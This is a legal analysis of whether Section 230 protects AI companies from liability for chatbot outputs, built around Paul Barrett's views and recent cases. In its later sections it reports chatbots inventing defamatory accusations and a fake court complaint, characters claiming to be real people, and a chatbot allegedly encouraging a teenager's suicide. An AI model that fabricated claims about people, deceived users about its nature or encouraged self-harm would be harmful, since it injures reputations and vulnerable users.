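# Paul Barrett's argument that Section 230 should not shield generative AI outputs

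## Section 230 and Barrett's case against applying it to generative AI

Paul Barrett is credited with arguing that Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act should not protect companies whose generative AI systems produce content themselves. The 1996 law protects online services from lawsuits over content that others supply. Barrett, a journalist and former deputy director of the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues more broadly in his main publications that AI companies should be held accountable under existing law, but he does not work out there how Section 230 applies to a chatbot's answer.

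### What the statute protects

The operative sentence of Section 230 bars courts from treating a provider or user of an "interactive computer service" as the publisher or speaker of information that came from "another information content provider". An interactive computer service is a website, app or other online service. Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (2026) gives the example of a user who defames someone on Facebook. The user is liable for the post, but Meta, which owns Facebook, is not.

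The statute, as quoted by the law firm Pillsbury, defines an information content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information". Protection therefore depends on a company's role in creating the content at issue. A newspaper is a service for its readers' comments and a content provider for its own articles, so Section 230 protects it against libel suits over the comments but not over the articles. Because the definition includes responsibility "in part", a service that helps make someone else's content unlawful can share responsibility for it. Courts ask whether the service materially contributed to the illegality.

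Congress passed Section 230 in response to two New York cases. In 1991 a federal court cleared the online service CompuServe of liability for libel, partly because the company had not reviewed the material. In 1995 a state court treated a competitor, Prodigy, as a publisher because it screened its message boards. A service that tried to clean up its boards therefore ran a greater legal risk than one that left them alone. Carson calls this a "narrow but critical problem" in *Learning from Section 230*, his March 2026 testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee.

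Courts soon read the law broadly. In Zeran v. America Online (1997), an anonymous user had posted ads on an AOL board for T-shirts joking about the Oklahoma City bombing and listed Kenneth Zeran's telephone number. Zeran received many abusive calls and sued AOL for being slow to remove the posts after he complained. Under older defamation law, a distributor such as a bookshop can be liable once it knows it is selling a libel, and Zeran wanted the same rule for AOL. The federal appeals court ruled that distributor liability is a kind of publisher liability, so Section 230 barred his claim even though AOL had notice. In a statement published by the Senate Commerce Committee, a witness warns that lower courts following the Zeran decision may extend the immunity to AI outputs, beyond what the statute's text permits.

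This protection, usually called "immunity", defeats a claim whether or not the conduct was harmful. A company that loses it still wins if the claimant cannot prove the rest of the case. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled that Section 230 is only a defence against liability, not an immunity from being sued. In *Section 230*, a running series on the news site Techdirt, Masnick and Beadon object that the law's real benefit was to end baseless cases as early as possible.

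Chatbots are hard to fit into the statute's two roles because of how they produce answers. A conventional search engine finds existing pages and shows links or excerpts, while a language model generates text. Its developers first train a neural network on enormous quantities of text, adjusting its numerical settings until it predicts well which word, or fragment of a word, comes next. When a user types a prompt, the model calculates a probability for each fragment that could follow. The system picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The resulting sentences may match nothing that anyone has written, although models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data, and many chatbots now run a web search and compose their answer from the results. Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham, told Fortune (2025) that immunity often survives where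 AI merely extracts quotations and snippets, as a search engine does. She distinguished this from content that a platform generates itself.

### Barrett on social media

Barrett worked in journalism for more than three decades, including nearly twenty years at The Wall Street Journal and twelve at Bloomberg Businessweek, before joining the Center in 2017. He was its deputy director for about seven years, according to Lawfare's *Paul M. Barrett*, and is now an adjunct professor at the NYU School of Law. He wrote about Section 230 as part of his work at the Center, most of which was about social media and its effects on democracy.

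His 2020 report for the Center examined growing calls to curtail or revoke Section 230. Critics said the law discourages companies from policing themselves, while defenders credited it with fostering free expression and innovation. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Regulating Social Media* summarises the report as concluding that Congress should keep the law but amend it significantly. That position concerned user-generated content and came two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

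In a later report, which Barrett discussed in an interview for Tech Policy Press' *The FTC and Social Media Regulation*, the Center recommended that Congress direct the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, to oversee the social media industry under powers the agency already uses elsewhere. This oversight does not require repealing Section 230, since Congress can set duties for platforms' own conduct while keeping their protection from liability for users' posts.

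The Center's brief in Gonzalez v. Google, listed among Barrett's publications on his profile page, bears more directly on the scope of the immunity. The family of a woman killed in the 2015 Paris attacks had sued Google, arguing in part that YouTube's recommendations of Islamic State videos were the company's own conduct and so fell outside Section 230. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Paul M. Barrett*, the Center urged the Supreme Court not to narrow the platforms' protection in a way that would allow lawsuits over recommendation systems. The Court resolved the case in May 2023 without deciding whether Section 230 covers such recommendations.

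So the Center defended immunity for an algorithm that selects and promotes other people's videos. That position is consistent with denying immunity to a system that writes its own text, because a third party made the videos, while there may be no third party to sue over the generated text. But the brief does not imply that generative AI should be denied immunity, and a reader could not deduce Barrett's view of chatbots from his record on social media alone.

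### *Safeguarding AI*

In June 2023, Barrett and Justin Hendrix, the editor of Tech Policy Press, published *Safeguarding AI*, Barrett's main work on generative AI. They examined eight risks: corporate secrecy, disinformation, cyberattacks, fraud, privacy violations, bias and hate speech, fabricated facts, and damage to the news business. Their thesis was that governments and companies should deal with these immediate harms first, and that doing so is also the best preparation for any more extreme danger from later systems.

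The paper relies heavily on the history of social media. According to the paper, Facebook, Twitter and YouTube grew quickly while promoting utopian ideals and became havens for trolls and disinformation operatives. By the time Congress began to debate restraints in late 2017, the companies had enough economic and political power to escape sustained federal regulation. Barrett and Hendrix conclude that generative AI should not receive the "deference" that social media companies long enjoyed.

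The context does not support reading "deference" there as a reference to Section 230. The surrounding passage is about Congress's failure to regulate, in contrast with the European Union, which had passed rules on transparency and competition in 2022. The paper never names Section 230. It comes closest in a passage on lobbying, which notes that Meta publicly endorsed regulation while its lobbyists quietly opposed specific proposals, including curbs on the "legal liability shield" for social media platforms. The paper uses this example to show that corporate support for regulation may disappear once a bill is under consideration. It does not address whether the same shield covers chatbots.

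Barrett and Hendrix look mainly to regulators and the companies themselves for remedies. They first recommend that government enforce existing law, with the FTC, the Justice Department, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and their state counterparts using their full authority under criminal, consumer protection, privacy and antitrust statutes. Enforcement actions, reviewed by judges, would establish clearer boundaries for acceptable conduct. "Generative AI should not get a pass simply because it is new", they write, particularly when the people selling it do not fully understand it. They also want Congress to strengthen the FTC or create a new digital regulator, require more disclosure, pass a federal privacy law and fund public research capacity. They say companies should disclose their data sources, test systems before release, label AI-generated content and find out why their models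 behave as they do.

None of these nine recommendations deals with immunity from suit, but Section 230 could limit one of them, "enforce existing law." Section 230 doesn't affect federal criminal law, but companies have raised it as a defense against civil enforcement by the FTC. They lost where courts found that they had helped develop the offending content. The statute can also hinder state agencies because it overrides inconsistent state laws. How much enforcing existing law can accomplish against an AI company therefore depends partly on whether the company counts as a content provider.

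The paper makes one observation about the difference between finding an answer and composing one. Discussing medical advice, Barrett and Hendrix grant that people already consult "Dr. Google", but point out that search engine users have to look at one or more contrasting websites, whereas a chatbot delivers a single seamless piece of prose in a trustworthy-sounding voice, and the user need not think about sources at all. Barrett and Hendrix add that most chatbots are designed to sound like people, which encourages users to rely on them too much. These points concern the danger of fabricated answers and a choice that designers make. A lawyer could use them in a case about negligence or product liability (responsibility for harm caused by a defective product), but Barrett and Hendrix draw no conclusion from them about who the speaker is under Section 230.

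Barrett's later publications return to social media. In its brief in the NetChoice litigation, over Florida and Texas laws restricting how platforms moderate content, the Center argued that the laws violated the First Amendment but urged the Supreme Court not to give the industry full immunity from regulation. This constitutional question is separate from the statutory immunity in Section 230. In a report on the 2024 elections, Barrett, Hendrix and Cecely Richard-Carvajal concluded that the main technological threat that year was the spread of false, hateful and violent content on social media, not AI-generated content as such. In April 2025, Bridgeman, Hendrix and Barrett (2025) noted in *Regulating Social Media Platforms*, their introduction to a symposium, that renewed efforts to repeal or reform Section 230 had stalled in Congress.

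### The legal claim and the policy claim

The statement that Section 230 "should not shield" AI outputs can be a claim about existing law or about what the law ought to be. The claim about existing law is that the statute does not cover these outputs because the company behind the model is at least partly responsible for creating them. A court can accept or reject that claim based on the text and the precedents. The claim about what the law ought to be is that AI companies should not have this immunity, whatever the 1996 text means. If courts interpret the statute to cover AI outputs, Congress would have to change the law to remove the immunity.

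A person can believe that Section 230 does not protect generative AI without believing that the law should withhold protection. Matt Perault, writing in Lawfare, argues that current protections do not apply to certain uses of generative AI, then asks whether the resulting lawsuits would drive language models out of mainstream use or favour large companies that can afford the legal fees. Someone who agrees with his reading of the statute and takes those worries seriously might want Congress to create a new protection. It is also possible to expect courts to follow Zeran and extend the immunity to generative AI, and for that reason to want Congress to remove it.

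Barrett's publications bear only indirectly on the policy claim. The refusal to give generative AI "a pass" is a reason to be suspicious of any special protection for the industry, and it would be odd to hold that view while favouring a broad new immunity. But it isn't a position on private lawsuits, because a government could regulate AI companies strictly while limiting the suits that individuals can bring. The publications contain no interpretation of "information content provider" and no explanation of how a model's output relates to its training data or the user's prompt, so the legal claim has to rest on the statute, the case law and other writers' arguments.

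## How to judge whether the statute covers a chatbot's answer

Courts can use an existing test to decide whether Section 230 covers AI outputs. In Barnes v. Yahoo, the Ninth Circuit held that a defendant must meet three conditions to be protected: it provides an interactive computer service, the claim treats it as a publisher or speaker, and the claim rests on content it did not create. A claimant can therefore overcome the defense by showing that any one condition is not met. The lawyer Jess Miers calls this test widely accepted and applies it to chatbots in Techdirt's *Yes, Section 230 Should Protect ChatGPT And Other Generative AI Tools* (2023).

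### The service and the claim

A chatbot that people use over the internet almost certainly counts as an interactive computer service, because the definition covers any "information service, system, or access software provider" that gives multiple users access to a server. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023) write in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* that a model running entirely on the user's own device might fall outside the definition, but that a developer could easily bring it within the definition, for instance by letting the model check the current time online.

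Whether a claim treats the company as a publisher depends on what the claimant is suing over. A defamation suit over a chatbot's answer does, because it accuses the company of publishing a false statement. A suit over a product's design may not. In Lemmon v. Snap (2021), the Ninth Circuit allowed a suit over a Snapchat filter that displayed how fast the user was travelling, after three people died while allegedly using it at high speed. In *Authorbots* (2023), Bambauer and Surdeanu object that such claims would gut the statute if courts generally allowed them. For now, a claimant who can describe the harm as a design defect may avoid Section 230 even if someone else supplied the words.

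### Who provided the information

In a defamation suit, the dispute is over whether the company was responsible "in whole or in part" for the content. *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions*, by the law professor Eric Goldman (2026), describes a court applying those words to LiveRamp, a data company accused of selling files on individuals. The court held that LiveRamp was at least partly the content provider of the files, so Section 230 did not protect it.

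If courts read the statute's phrase "in part" literally, almost any website could lose protection, since websites routinely trim, sort and format what users post. Courts avoid that result with the material contribution test, which treats a service as a co-creator only if it contributes to what makes the content unlawful.

The leading case is Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com (2008), about a website for people seeking shared housing. The site made users answer its own questions from drop-down menus, and some of the answers expressed housing preferences that the claimants considered illegal discrimination. The Ninth Circuit denied protection for that part of the site. It upheld protection for a blank "additional comments" box, because the site had not asked users to write anything unlawful there. To lose protection, a service must "directly participate in developing the alleged illegality".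 (Roommates.com eventually won anyway, because the courts decided that the Fair Housing Act did not reach the renting of rooms.)

Courts call a feature like the blank box a neutral tool, meaning that people can use it lawfully or unlawfully. In Kimzey v. Yelp (2016), the Ninth Circuit distinguished displaying content from "responsibility for what makes the displayed content illegal or actionable". The Tenth Circuit had applied a similar rule in FTC v. Accusearch (2009), asking whether the service "specifically encourages development of what is offensive about the content".

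For a chatbot's answer, a court therefore has to ask more than who composed the sentence. In a libel case, the unlawful part is the false and damaging assertion, so the court has to find out where that assertion came from.

### The case against coverage

The best-known remarks against coverage came from Justice Neil Gorsuch during the U.S. Supreme Court argument in Gonzalez v. Google in February 2023. He started from the statute's definition of an access software provider, which includes "picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting content". Gorsuch treated those activities as protected and reasoned that a company must do more to become a content provider. He said that artificial intelligence "generates poetry, it generates polemics today", and that this goes beyond picking or digesting and "is not protected".

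Gorsuch then said "let's assume that's right" and moved on to YouTube's recommendations. The remark was a premise in a question to the plaintiffs' lawyer, Eric Schnapper, about whether the Court should send the case back because the neutral tools test did not consider whether a neutral algorithm can generate content. The Court did not rule on Section 230 in Gonzalez, so Gorsuch's view is not binding. His view also partly favours AI companies, because he treated digesting as protected and a summary is a kind of digest. Schnapper disputed that digesting was protected here, arguing that the list applies only to software providers and that YouTube is not one.

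Senator Ron Wyden and former Representative Christopher Cox, who wrote the law, also reject coverage. Wyden and Cox (2023) argue that it does not protect anyone who creates content even in part, and that applications such as ChatGPT "by definition, create content". But courts interpret the text that Congress enacted, and give little weight to what two of its members wrote 27 years later. The argument is also too broad, because a chatbot that reproduces a quotation has not created the quotation. Perault is more careful in *Section 230 Won't Protect ChatGPT*. He regards ChatGPT as a co-creator of its output but confines his conclusion to certain uses.

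Eugene Volokh, a law professor who has written at length on AI and libel, rejects the defence that a model only rearranges other people's text. In a passage summarised by the Daily Journal, he points out that people also build their sentences out of words and patterns they have met before, and the law still holds them responsible for their libels. He also argues, in a line that Reason quotes, that immunity for AI libel would "completely cut off any recourse for the libeled person, against anyone". The victim of a libellous Facebook post can still sue its author, but if a model makes up the accusation, there may be no other author to sue. Immunity in that case is hard to reconcile with a statute about information "provided by another".

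Most academics who have considered the question seem to agree with Volokh's conclusion. *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era* (2024) reports a scholarly consensus that generative models are not platforms and should not have platforms' defences.

### The replies

Miers wrote her 2023 article in reply to Perault. Lawfare noted that she was then legal advocacy counsel at Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group. She compares ChatGPT to search engines. In O'Kroley v. Fastcase (2016), the Sixth Circuit protected the snippets that Google automatically generates for its search results, because their text came from other people's pages. In Obado v. Magedson (2014), a district court protected suggested search terms, which it said showed only that other websites and users had connected the plaintiff's name with them.

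These precedents support immunity when a chatbot repeats what it has found, but much less when it asserts something new. A search snippet contains another person's words, and a suggested search term makes no statement, but a chatbot can state that a named person stole money when nobody has ever said so.

Miers also argues that the user's prompt drives the output. ChatGPT produces nothing until someone types, so she likens it to the blank box in Roommates.com. In a comment beneath the article, she called this the strongest argument for coverage and conceded that the argument about remixed content was not. It is a good argument when the prompt contains the accusation, but a user who only asks who somebody is has supplied nothing unlawful. The blank box also displayed what users had typed into it, which a chatbot's answer generally does not.

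Miers, now a law professor at the University of Akron, has since changed her position. She told Reason in January 2026 that chatbots produce speech reflecting their developers' editorial framing, which makes the companies "at least partial 'creators'" and puts them outside Section 230. She still finds it hard to justify liability when a user deliberately gets around reasonable safeguards.

Bambauer and Surdeanu, a law professor and a computer scientist at the University of Arizona, expect Section 230 to protect ChatGPT's developers in many cases. They argue that when the model restates a claim from its training data, even in different words, most precedent would treat this as ordinary publishing because the meaning is not new. They accept that ChatGPT is probably a content provider, and that Section 230 does not apply, if the claim has no basis in the data. They also accept that OpenAI might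 lose the protection because it pays trainers to grade answers. So they disagree with Volokh and Perault mainly about how often a chatbot is only restating its training data, and hardly at all about claims it invents.

They add that, in practice, a claimant will struggle to prove that the model created a statement instead of retrieving it, since ChatGPT keeps no record of where its words came from. This argument is weaker now than it was in 2023 because, when a chatbot searches the web and links to its sources, a court can compare the answer with those pages.

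More recent arguments for coverage rely on neutrality. The lawyer Collin Walke told Fortune in 2025 that some courts do not hold a company responsible for its algorithm's output if the algorithm is "content neutral". Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) cites Force v. Facebook (2019), in which the Second Circuit protected algorithms that had suggested Hamas content to users. It also cites Ryan v. X Corp. (2024), in which a California federal court held that X kept its protection when it used AI to moderate posts. But in both cases other people had written the posts, and the algorithms only affected who saw them. The law firm warns that an AI summary of user reviews may count as new content. Neutrality may not protect even recommendations in every court, since the Third Circuit denied protection to TikTok's recommendation algorithm in Anderson v. TikTok (2024).

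The statute requires a content provider to be a "person or entity", and Henderson and colleagues note that an AI system is neither. This counts against a more inventive suggestion, that the chatbot itself might be the "other" content provider because a company like Alphabet cannot predict everything its assistant will write.

### Why the design matters

Henderson and colleagues conclude that the answer depends on the system. A basic language model that writes freely is unlikely to qualify for protection in many cases. A system that can only quote existing pages probably qualifies, because it closely resembles the search features that courts have protected.

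Chatbots that compose their answers from search results fall between these cases. They can combine several sources accurately, but they can also add a claim that appears in none of the sources. A citation does not fix this, and may make it worse by suggesting that a reputable source supports the added claim.

Immunity may also depend on who supplies the human feedback used to train the model. A company that hires contractors to write model answers and refine the system's message looks more like an author, while ratings that users volunteer may count as third-party content. Henderson and colleagues argue that relying on users' ratings strengthens the claim to immunity but leaves the model open to manipulation by those users, while curating the answers in-house is technically safer but weakens the claim. They also think that a service hosting only other companies' models probably has immunity,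 even if the models' creators do not.

Companies might also rely on Section 230(c)(2), a separate provision that protects good-faith efforts to restrict objectionable material. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* says this defence might apply where a system mainly quotes others and filters out harmful passages, but doubts that it covers messages the company created itself. The Daily Journal article rejects the defence for any generated text, arguing that the provision assumes a platform is moderating someone else's content.

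### One accusation in five versions

Suppose a chatbot falsely tells someone that Jane Roe, an accountant, embezzled from a client, and Roe sues the AI company for defamation. The company runs an online service and Roe is treating it as a publisher, so whether the statute covers the answer depends on who provided the accusation.

The easiest case for the company is one in which a web page accuses Roe and the chatbot quotes the accusation with a link. The page's author created the libel, and Section 230 almost certainly protects the company. Even Schnapper, who wanted a narrow reading of the law in Gonzalez, agreed that a search engine is not liable for a snippet calling John Doe a shoplifter, because "they didn't write that". The company could still lose protection for how the chatbot frames the quotation. Henderson and colleagues give the example of a system that answered a question about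 what to do during a seizure by quoting the part of a medical website headed "Do Not Do This". Likewise, if the page repeats the accusation against Roe only to refute it, a chatbot that quotes the accusation alone as fact has supplied the falsehood itself.

Suppose the chatbot faithfully summarises the page in its own words. The company's system has written the sentence, but the accusation still comes from the page's author, so the material contribution test favours protection. I think protection is probable (Bambauer and Surdeanu would agree), though less certain than for a quotation. Roe can point to the words "in part", and a court may decide that composing a summary is more than publishing. Protection also depends heavily on the summary being faithful. If the page says that Roe is under investigation and the chatbot writes that she embezzled, the defamatory accusation comes from the chatbot.

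In a third case, the user types the false accusation and asks the chatbot to polish it. The user created the libel, and if the chatbot only fixes the grammar, the company has a good argument that it provided a neutral tool. If the chatbot adds an invented sum of money or a fictitious witness, the company has probably helped create the unlawful part.

The closest ruling is Bouck v. Meta, from a federal court in California in March 2026. Investors alleged that scammers had used Meta's AI advertising tool to produce text and images for fraudulent stock advertisements. The judge rejected Meta's Section 230 defence at that stage. He wrote that the scammers had inspired the wording, "but that language is still the creation of Meta". On the same day he applied Section 230 in a companion case, Suddeth v. Meta, where the plaintiffs complained only that Meta's algorithms had amplified the scammers'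 advertisements. Goldman (2026), in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, suggests that Bouck could be read to exclude new material from the statute but not verbatim repetition of what the user provided.

Bouck is a limited precedent. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) points out that the judge had to assume the allegations were true and that the decision does not bind other courts. The judge later dismissed the suit on other grounds. But Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) describes courts growing more reluctant to apply the protection at this early stage, and the ruling fits that trend. It remains unclear whether the statute covers a chatbot's answer that adds no facts but makes the user's accusation more persuasive.

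The company's claim to protection is weakest when a user asks a neutral question, such as "Who is Jane Roe?", and the chatbot invents an accusation of embezzlement. The user supplied only a name and no page contains the accusation, so the unlawful part came from the company's system. Section 230 should not protect the company here. This is the strongest case for the view credited to Barrett, and writers who otherwise disagree about coverage support it. The precedent is less settled than the reasoning, however. In August 2026, Crowell & Moring still described the treatment of generative features that transform or summarise content as a question of first impression.

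Finally, suppose the user copies that invention into a post on a social network. The AI company is still the source of the accusation and gains no protection from the user's decision to repeat it. The social network has an ordinary Section 230 defence, even if a model wrote every word of the post, because the network had no part in creating it.

The user's own position is less certain. Section 230 protects users of online services as well as providers, so the user might argue that the AI company provided the information. This defence is stronger the more clearly the AI company is the author. During oral argument in Gonzalez, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether retweeting a video creates new content, and Schnapper replied that someone who passes on a libel is not a "user" in the statute's sense. The Court did not resolve the point. Bambauer and Surdeanu think a user who obtained the accusation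 through leading questions may also be a content provider, which would weaken the defence.

A rule that Section 230 never covers generative AI outputs would therefore be too broad. It would take protection away from the social network in the last version, from a company whose chatbot accurately quotes a page, and probably from one whose chatbot faithfully summarises it. The statute's text supports a narrower rule, which denies a company protection for unlawful content that its own system has added.

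## What a claimant must still prove without the immunity

If Jane Roe convinces a court that Section 230 does not cover the accusation a chatbot invented about her, she still has to prove that the AI company defamed her. In most chatbot suits so far, the two sides have argued about such ordinary questions of liability rather than Section 230.

A claimant who survives a motion to dismiss has not yet proved anything, because at that stage the judge assumes that the allegations are true and asks whether they would add up to a valid claim. The two sides then exchange evidence (discovery). On a motion for summary judgment, the judge looks at that evidence and decides whether it leaves anything for a jury to resolve.

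### Defamation

A person suing for defamation must generally show that the defendant made a false and damaging statement about her to someone else, that the defendant was at fault, and that she suffered harm. A Georgia court addressed most of these requirements in Walters v. OpenAI.

In 2023 a journalist, Fred Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit filed by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT said the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling from the foundation. Walters had nothing to do with the suit. When Riehl asked for the text of the complaint, ChatGPT made up the whole document, including a wrong case number, according to Walters's account in Law360's *Amicus Warns Against Immunity, Lays Out Path Forward In ChatGPT Defamation Case*.

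OpenAI first asked the court to dismiss the case. Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* lists OpenAI's arguments: Riehl did not and could not understand the statement as defamatory, a ChatGPT answer is not a publication, and Walters is a public figure who could not show the necessary fault. The court refused in January 2024 without explaining why. After discovery, on 19 May 2025, Judge Tracie Cason granted OpenAI summary judgment on three independent grounds.

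A Delaware case has gone better for the claimant so far. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Google in October 2025 over 22 statements by its AI tools, including invented accusations of rape and an invented criminal record. In July 2026 the judge refused to dismiss the suit (Adams, 2026, *Starbuck v. Google LLC*). Google had assumed for its motion that an AI output can be defamatory, and challenged the allegations of publication, fault and damage instead.

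Falsity is usually easy to prove when a model has made something up, and Google does not contend that the statements about Starbuck are true. It is harder to prove that a reader would take the answer as fact. Cason ruled that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have done so. ChatGPT had shown him repeated warnings about errors, he knew from experience that it sometimes invented things, and the lawsuit was more recent than the model's training data. Within 90 minutes he knew the accusation was false. Goldman observes in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that suits of this kind have no future if disclaimers are enough to defeat liability.

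But Riehl was an unusually sceptical reader, and the ruling might not apply to someone who trusts the answer. Adams would not consider Google's disclaimers until there was evidence of their wording and of who had seen them. She also noted that Delaware law does not require proof that the recipient believed the statement.

Publication is also difficult to prove. A chatbot, unlike a newspaper, writes each answer for one user, so the victim may be the only person who saw the accusation. If Roe obtained the answer by asking about herself, it would not count as publication unless somebody else received it too.

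Much of Starbuck's case on this point comes from the chatbot. He alleges that Google's AI told him it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that he was asking the court to believe a system he accuses of constant falsehood. Adams accepted the figure for now, because at this stage Delaware courts ask only whether success is possible, a lower standard than in federal court. A chatbot does not ordinarily have a record of what it has told other users, so it may well have made up this number too. Starbuck also described two people who approached him after reading the AI's claims. He did not name them, and his lawyer conceded that the case would eventually need their names and testimony.

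Fault is the hardest element to prove because it depends on what people did or knew. A private individual like Roe usually has to show negligence, or a failure by the company to take reasonable care. A public figure has to show "actual malice," meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The claimant must trace that state of mind to the people in the company who were responsible for the publication, but when a model generates a false statement and displays it seconds later, no employee has read it.

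Walters could not show negligence or actual malice. He argued that OpenAI was negligent for releasing a system it knew would make things up. Cason replied that this rule would make OpenAI liable for every mistake, however careful it had been, which is strict liability rather than negligence. Walters had no evidence of what a careful publisher would have done differently, and he did not rebut an expert who called OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors industry-leading. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains that because he could not show negligence, he could not show actual malice either, which requires "clear and convincing evidence".

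AEI (2025) considers the outcome good policy because it encourages companies to warn users and reduce errors. Goldman has reservations because OpenAI is so dominant that it more or less sets the industry standard it has to meet, and smaller companies may struggle to meet that standard. In a brief covered by Law360, an NYU law clinic proposed asking whether a safer design was possible. That would give claimants something more definite to prove, such as that an affordable check against real court records would have caught the accusation.

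Without the immunity, a claimant may do better by complaining first. A complaint can be valuable evidence, because a company that knows about a specific falsehood and does nothing looks much more culpable than one that knows only that its model makes mistakes. Starbuck posted about the problem on X in 2023 and 2024, and a Google employee corresponded with him about it. He then sent two notices to Google's legal department in the summer of 2025, before any of the 22 statements in his suit. Zeran had also complained to AOL, but Section 230 barred his claim anyway.

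Adams thought the responsible people might have received the notices and chosen not to act. But neither side gave her copies, so she did not know which statements the notices identified. Correcting a model is also harder than deleting a post from a website, because the model generates a new answer each time. Google complained that Starbuck had not explained how the company could have fixed the problem.

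As further evidence of malice, Starbuck says Google's AI admitted to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Adams called the theory sensational but would not reject it before discovery, and Calvert (2026) repeats her word in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*. A model generates a description of its own design in the same way as any other answer, so this "admission" will be weak evidence unless Google's records or employees confirm it.

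Walters also lost on a third ground, damages. He conceded in his deposition that he had suffered no actual harm, and he could not seek punitive damages because he had never asked for a retraction. Starbuck alleges emotional distress, including fear of an attack on his family, and Adams held that this was enough for the suit to continue. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, alleges the more concrete harm of lost business. It sued Google in 2025, claiming that an AI summary in Google's search results falsely reported that the state's attorney general was suing the company. It says customers cancelled contracts as a result.

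Roe's case would be much stronger than Walters's if a client read the accusation, believed it and dropped her. She is not a public figure, so negligence would probably be enough, and she would have a witness and a loss of income. She would still need evidence of what a careful company would have done.

### Product liability and negligence

Claimants who allege that a chatbot encouraged self-harm or violence argue that the company sold a dangerous product or failed to take reasonable care. These claims do not depend on a false statement about anyone.

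The leading ruling is *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Sewell Setzer III, who was 14, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, an app whose characters imitate fictional people, celebrities and others. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google. The defendants argued mainly that the First Amendment barred the suit and that the app was not a product. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress but let Garcia's other claims proceed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the allegations were true.

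Product liability appeals to claimants because it can be strict. Under Florida law, someone injured by a defective product does not always have to show that the manufacturer was careless. But the doctrine developed around objects such as cars and water heaters, and courts generally do not treat ideas or words as products. They have rejected product claims over the content of video games and Dungeons & Dragons books, for example. Conway relied partly on a Florida case about a pedestrian struck by a Lyft driver, in which the court treated the Lyft app as a product because the alleged defect was in the app, not in any ideas it expressed. She held that Character.AI was a product to the extent that Garcia's claims arose from its design.

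A claimant then has to prove a defect, which can be an unsafe design or a missing warning. Garcia complained that the app did not check users' ages or let them exclude indecent content, and that its characters used human mannerisms such as stuttering. Barrett and Hendrix worry about chatbots that sound human, and Garcia claimed that this was a design defect.

Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, considers the distinction between design and content illusory, because no one can discuss what is wrong with the app without discussing what it does. This is a serious objection to the claim about human mannerisms, which consist largely of words. It is less persuasive for age checks, which a court can assess without judging any particular sentence, although Goldman argues that the First Amendment would prevent courts from requiring them. Roe would gain little from product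 liability even if the distinction holds, since her whole injury comes from the content of one sentence.

Negligence requires a duty of care. Florida law does not normally make someone responsible for preventing another person's suicide unless they have custody of that person, as a hospital does, and Garcia conceded that the defendants had no physical custody of her son. Conway found a duty on the broader principle that someone whose activity creates a foreseeable risk, and who can control that risk, must take precautions. She concluded that the defendants had created such a risk by releasing the app, given the allegations that they knew about its dangers.

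Garcia also alleged that Google had built the app's underlying model, had earlier refused to release its own chatbot on safety grounds, and had supplied Character Technologies, which ran the app, with essential computing power. Conway held that Google could therefore be liable as a component manufacturer. Goldman warns that the same reasoning could expose any developer to strict liability for harm from other companies' products that use its model.

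Duty is harder to prove when the person harmed took no part in the conversation. A woman whose husband died in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss her suit, arguing that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. What OpenAI could have foreseen may depend on how explicit the gunman was and whether its systems flagged the conversations.

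Finally, the claimant must show that the defect or carelessness caused the injury. Causation is the main dispute in Raine v. OpenAI. Matthew and Maria Raine sued in a California state court in August 2025 after the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that ChatGPT isolated him from his family and became his "suicide coach" (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). OpenAI replied that November that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had reported recurring suicidal thoughts dating from years before he used it. OpenAI said in its filing that a "full reading" of the conversations shows that ChatGPT did not cause his death (quoted in Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*, 2025).

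Neither of OpenAI's points settles the matter, because a dangerous product can still harm a person already at risk, and a chatbot that recommends a helpline many times can also write things that make a suicide more likely. But the Raines will need to show that a safer design would probably have changed the outcome, which is hard to prove about any suicide. Causation is also a problem for a claim about a missing warning, because a warning that nobody would have read could not have prevented the injury. Garcia alleged that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known the risks, and Conway accepted that allegation at the pleading stage.

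Government agencies can sometimes avoid these difficulties by suing over how a company describes its product. The Florida Attorney General has sued OpenAI under the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, alleging that the company misrepresented ChatGPT. Garcia used the same law in her private suit, alleging that characters insisted they were real people. The state's case resembles what Barrett and Hendrix recommended when they called on government to enforce existing law.

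### The First Amendment defence

AI companies also argue that the Constitution protects what their chatbots produce. This defence is separate from Section 230, and Congress cannot remove it by amending the statute. In Garcia's lawsuit, Character Technologies relied on many cases in which courts dismissed negligence and product claims over allegedly harmful speech, including speech that allegedly led a minor to suicide. AEI's *Free speech or culpable conduct when role playing chatbots allegedly harm minors* describes a second argument, that a ruling for Garcia would violate users' right to receive the chatbots' speech.

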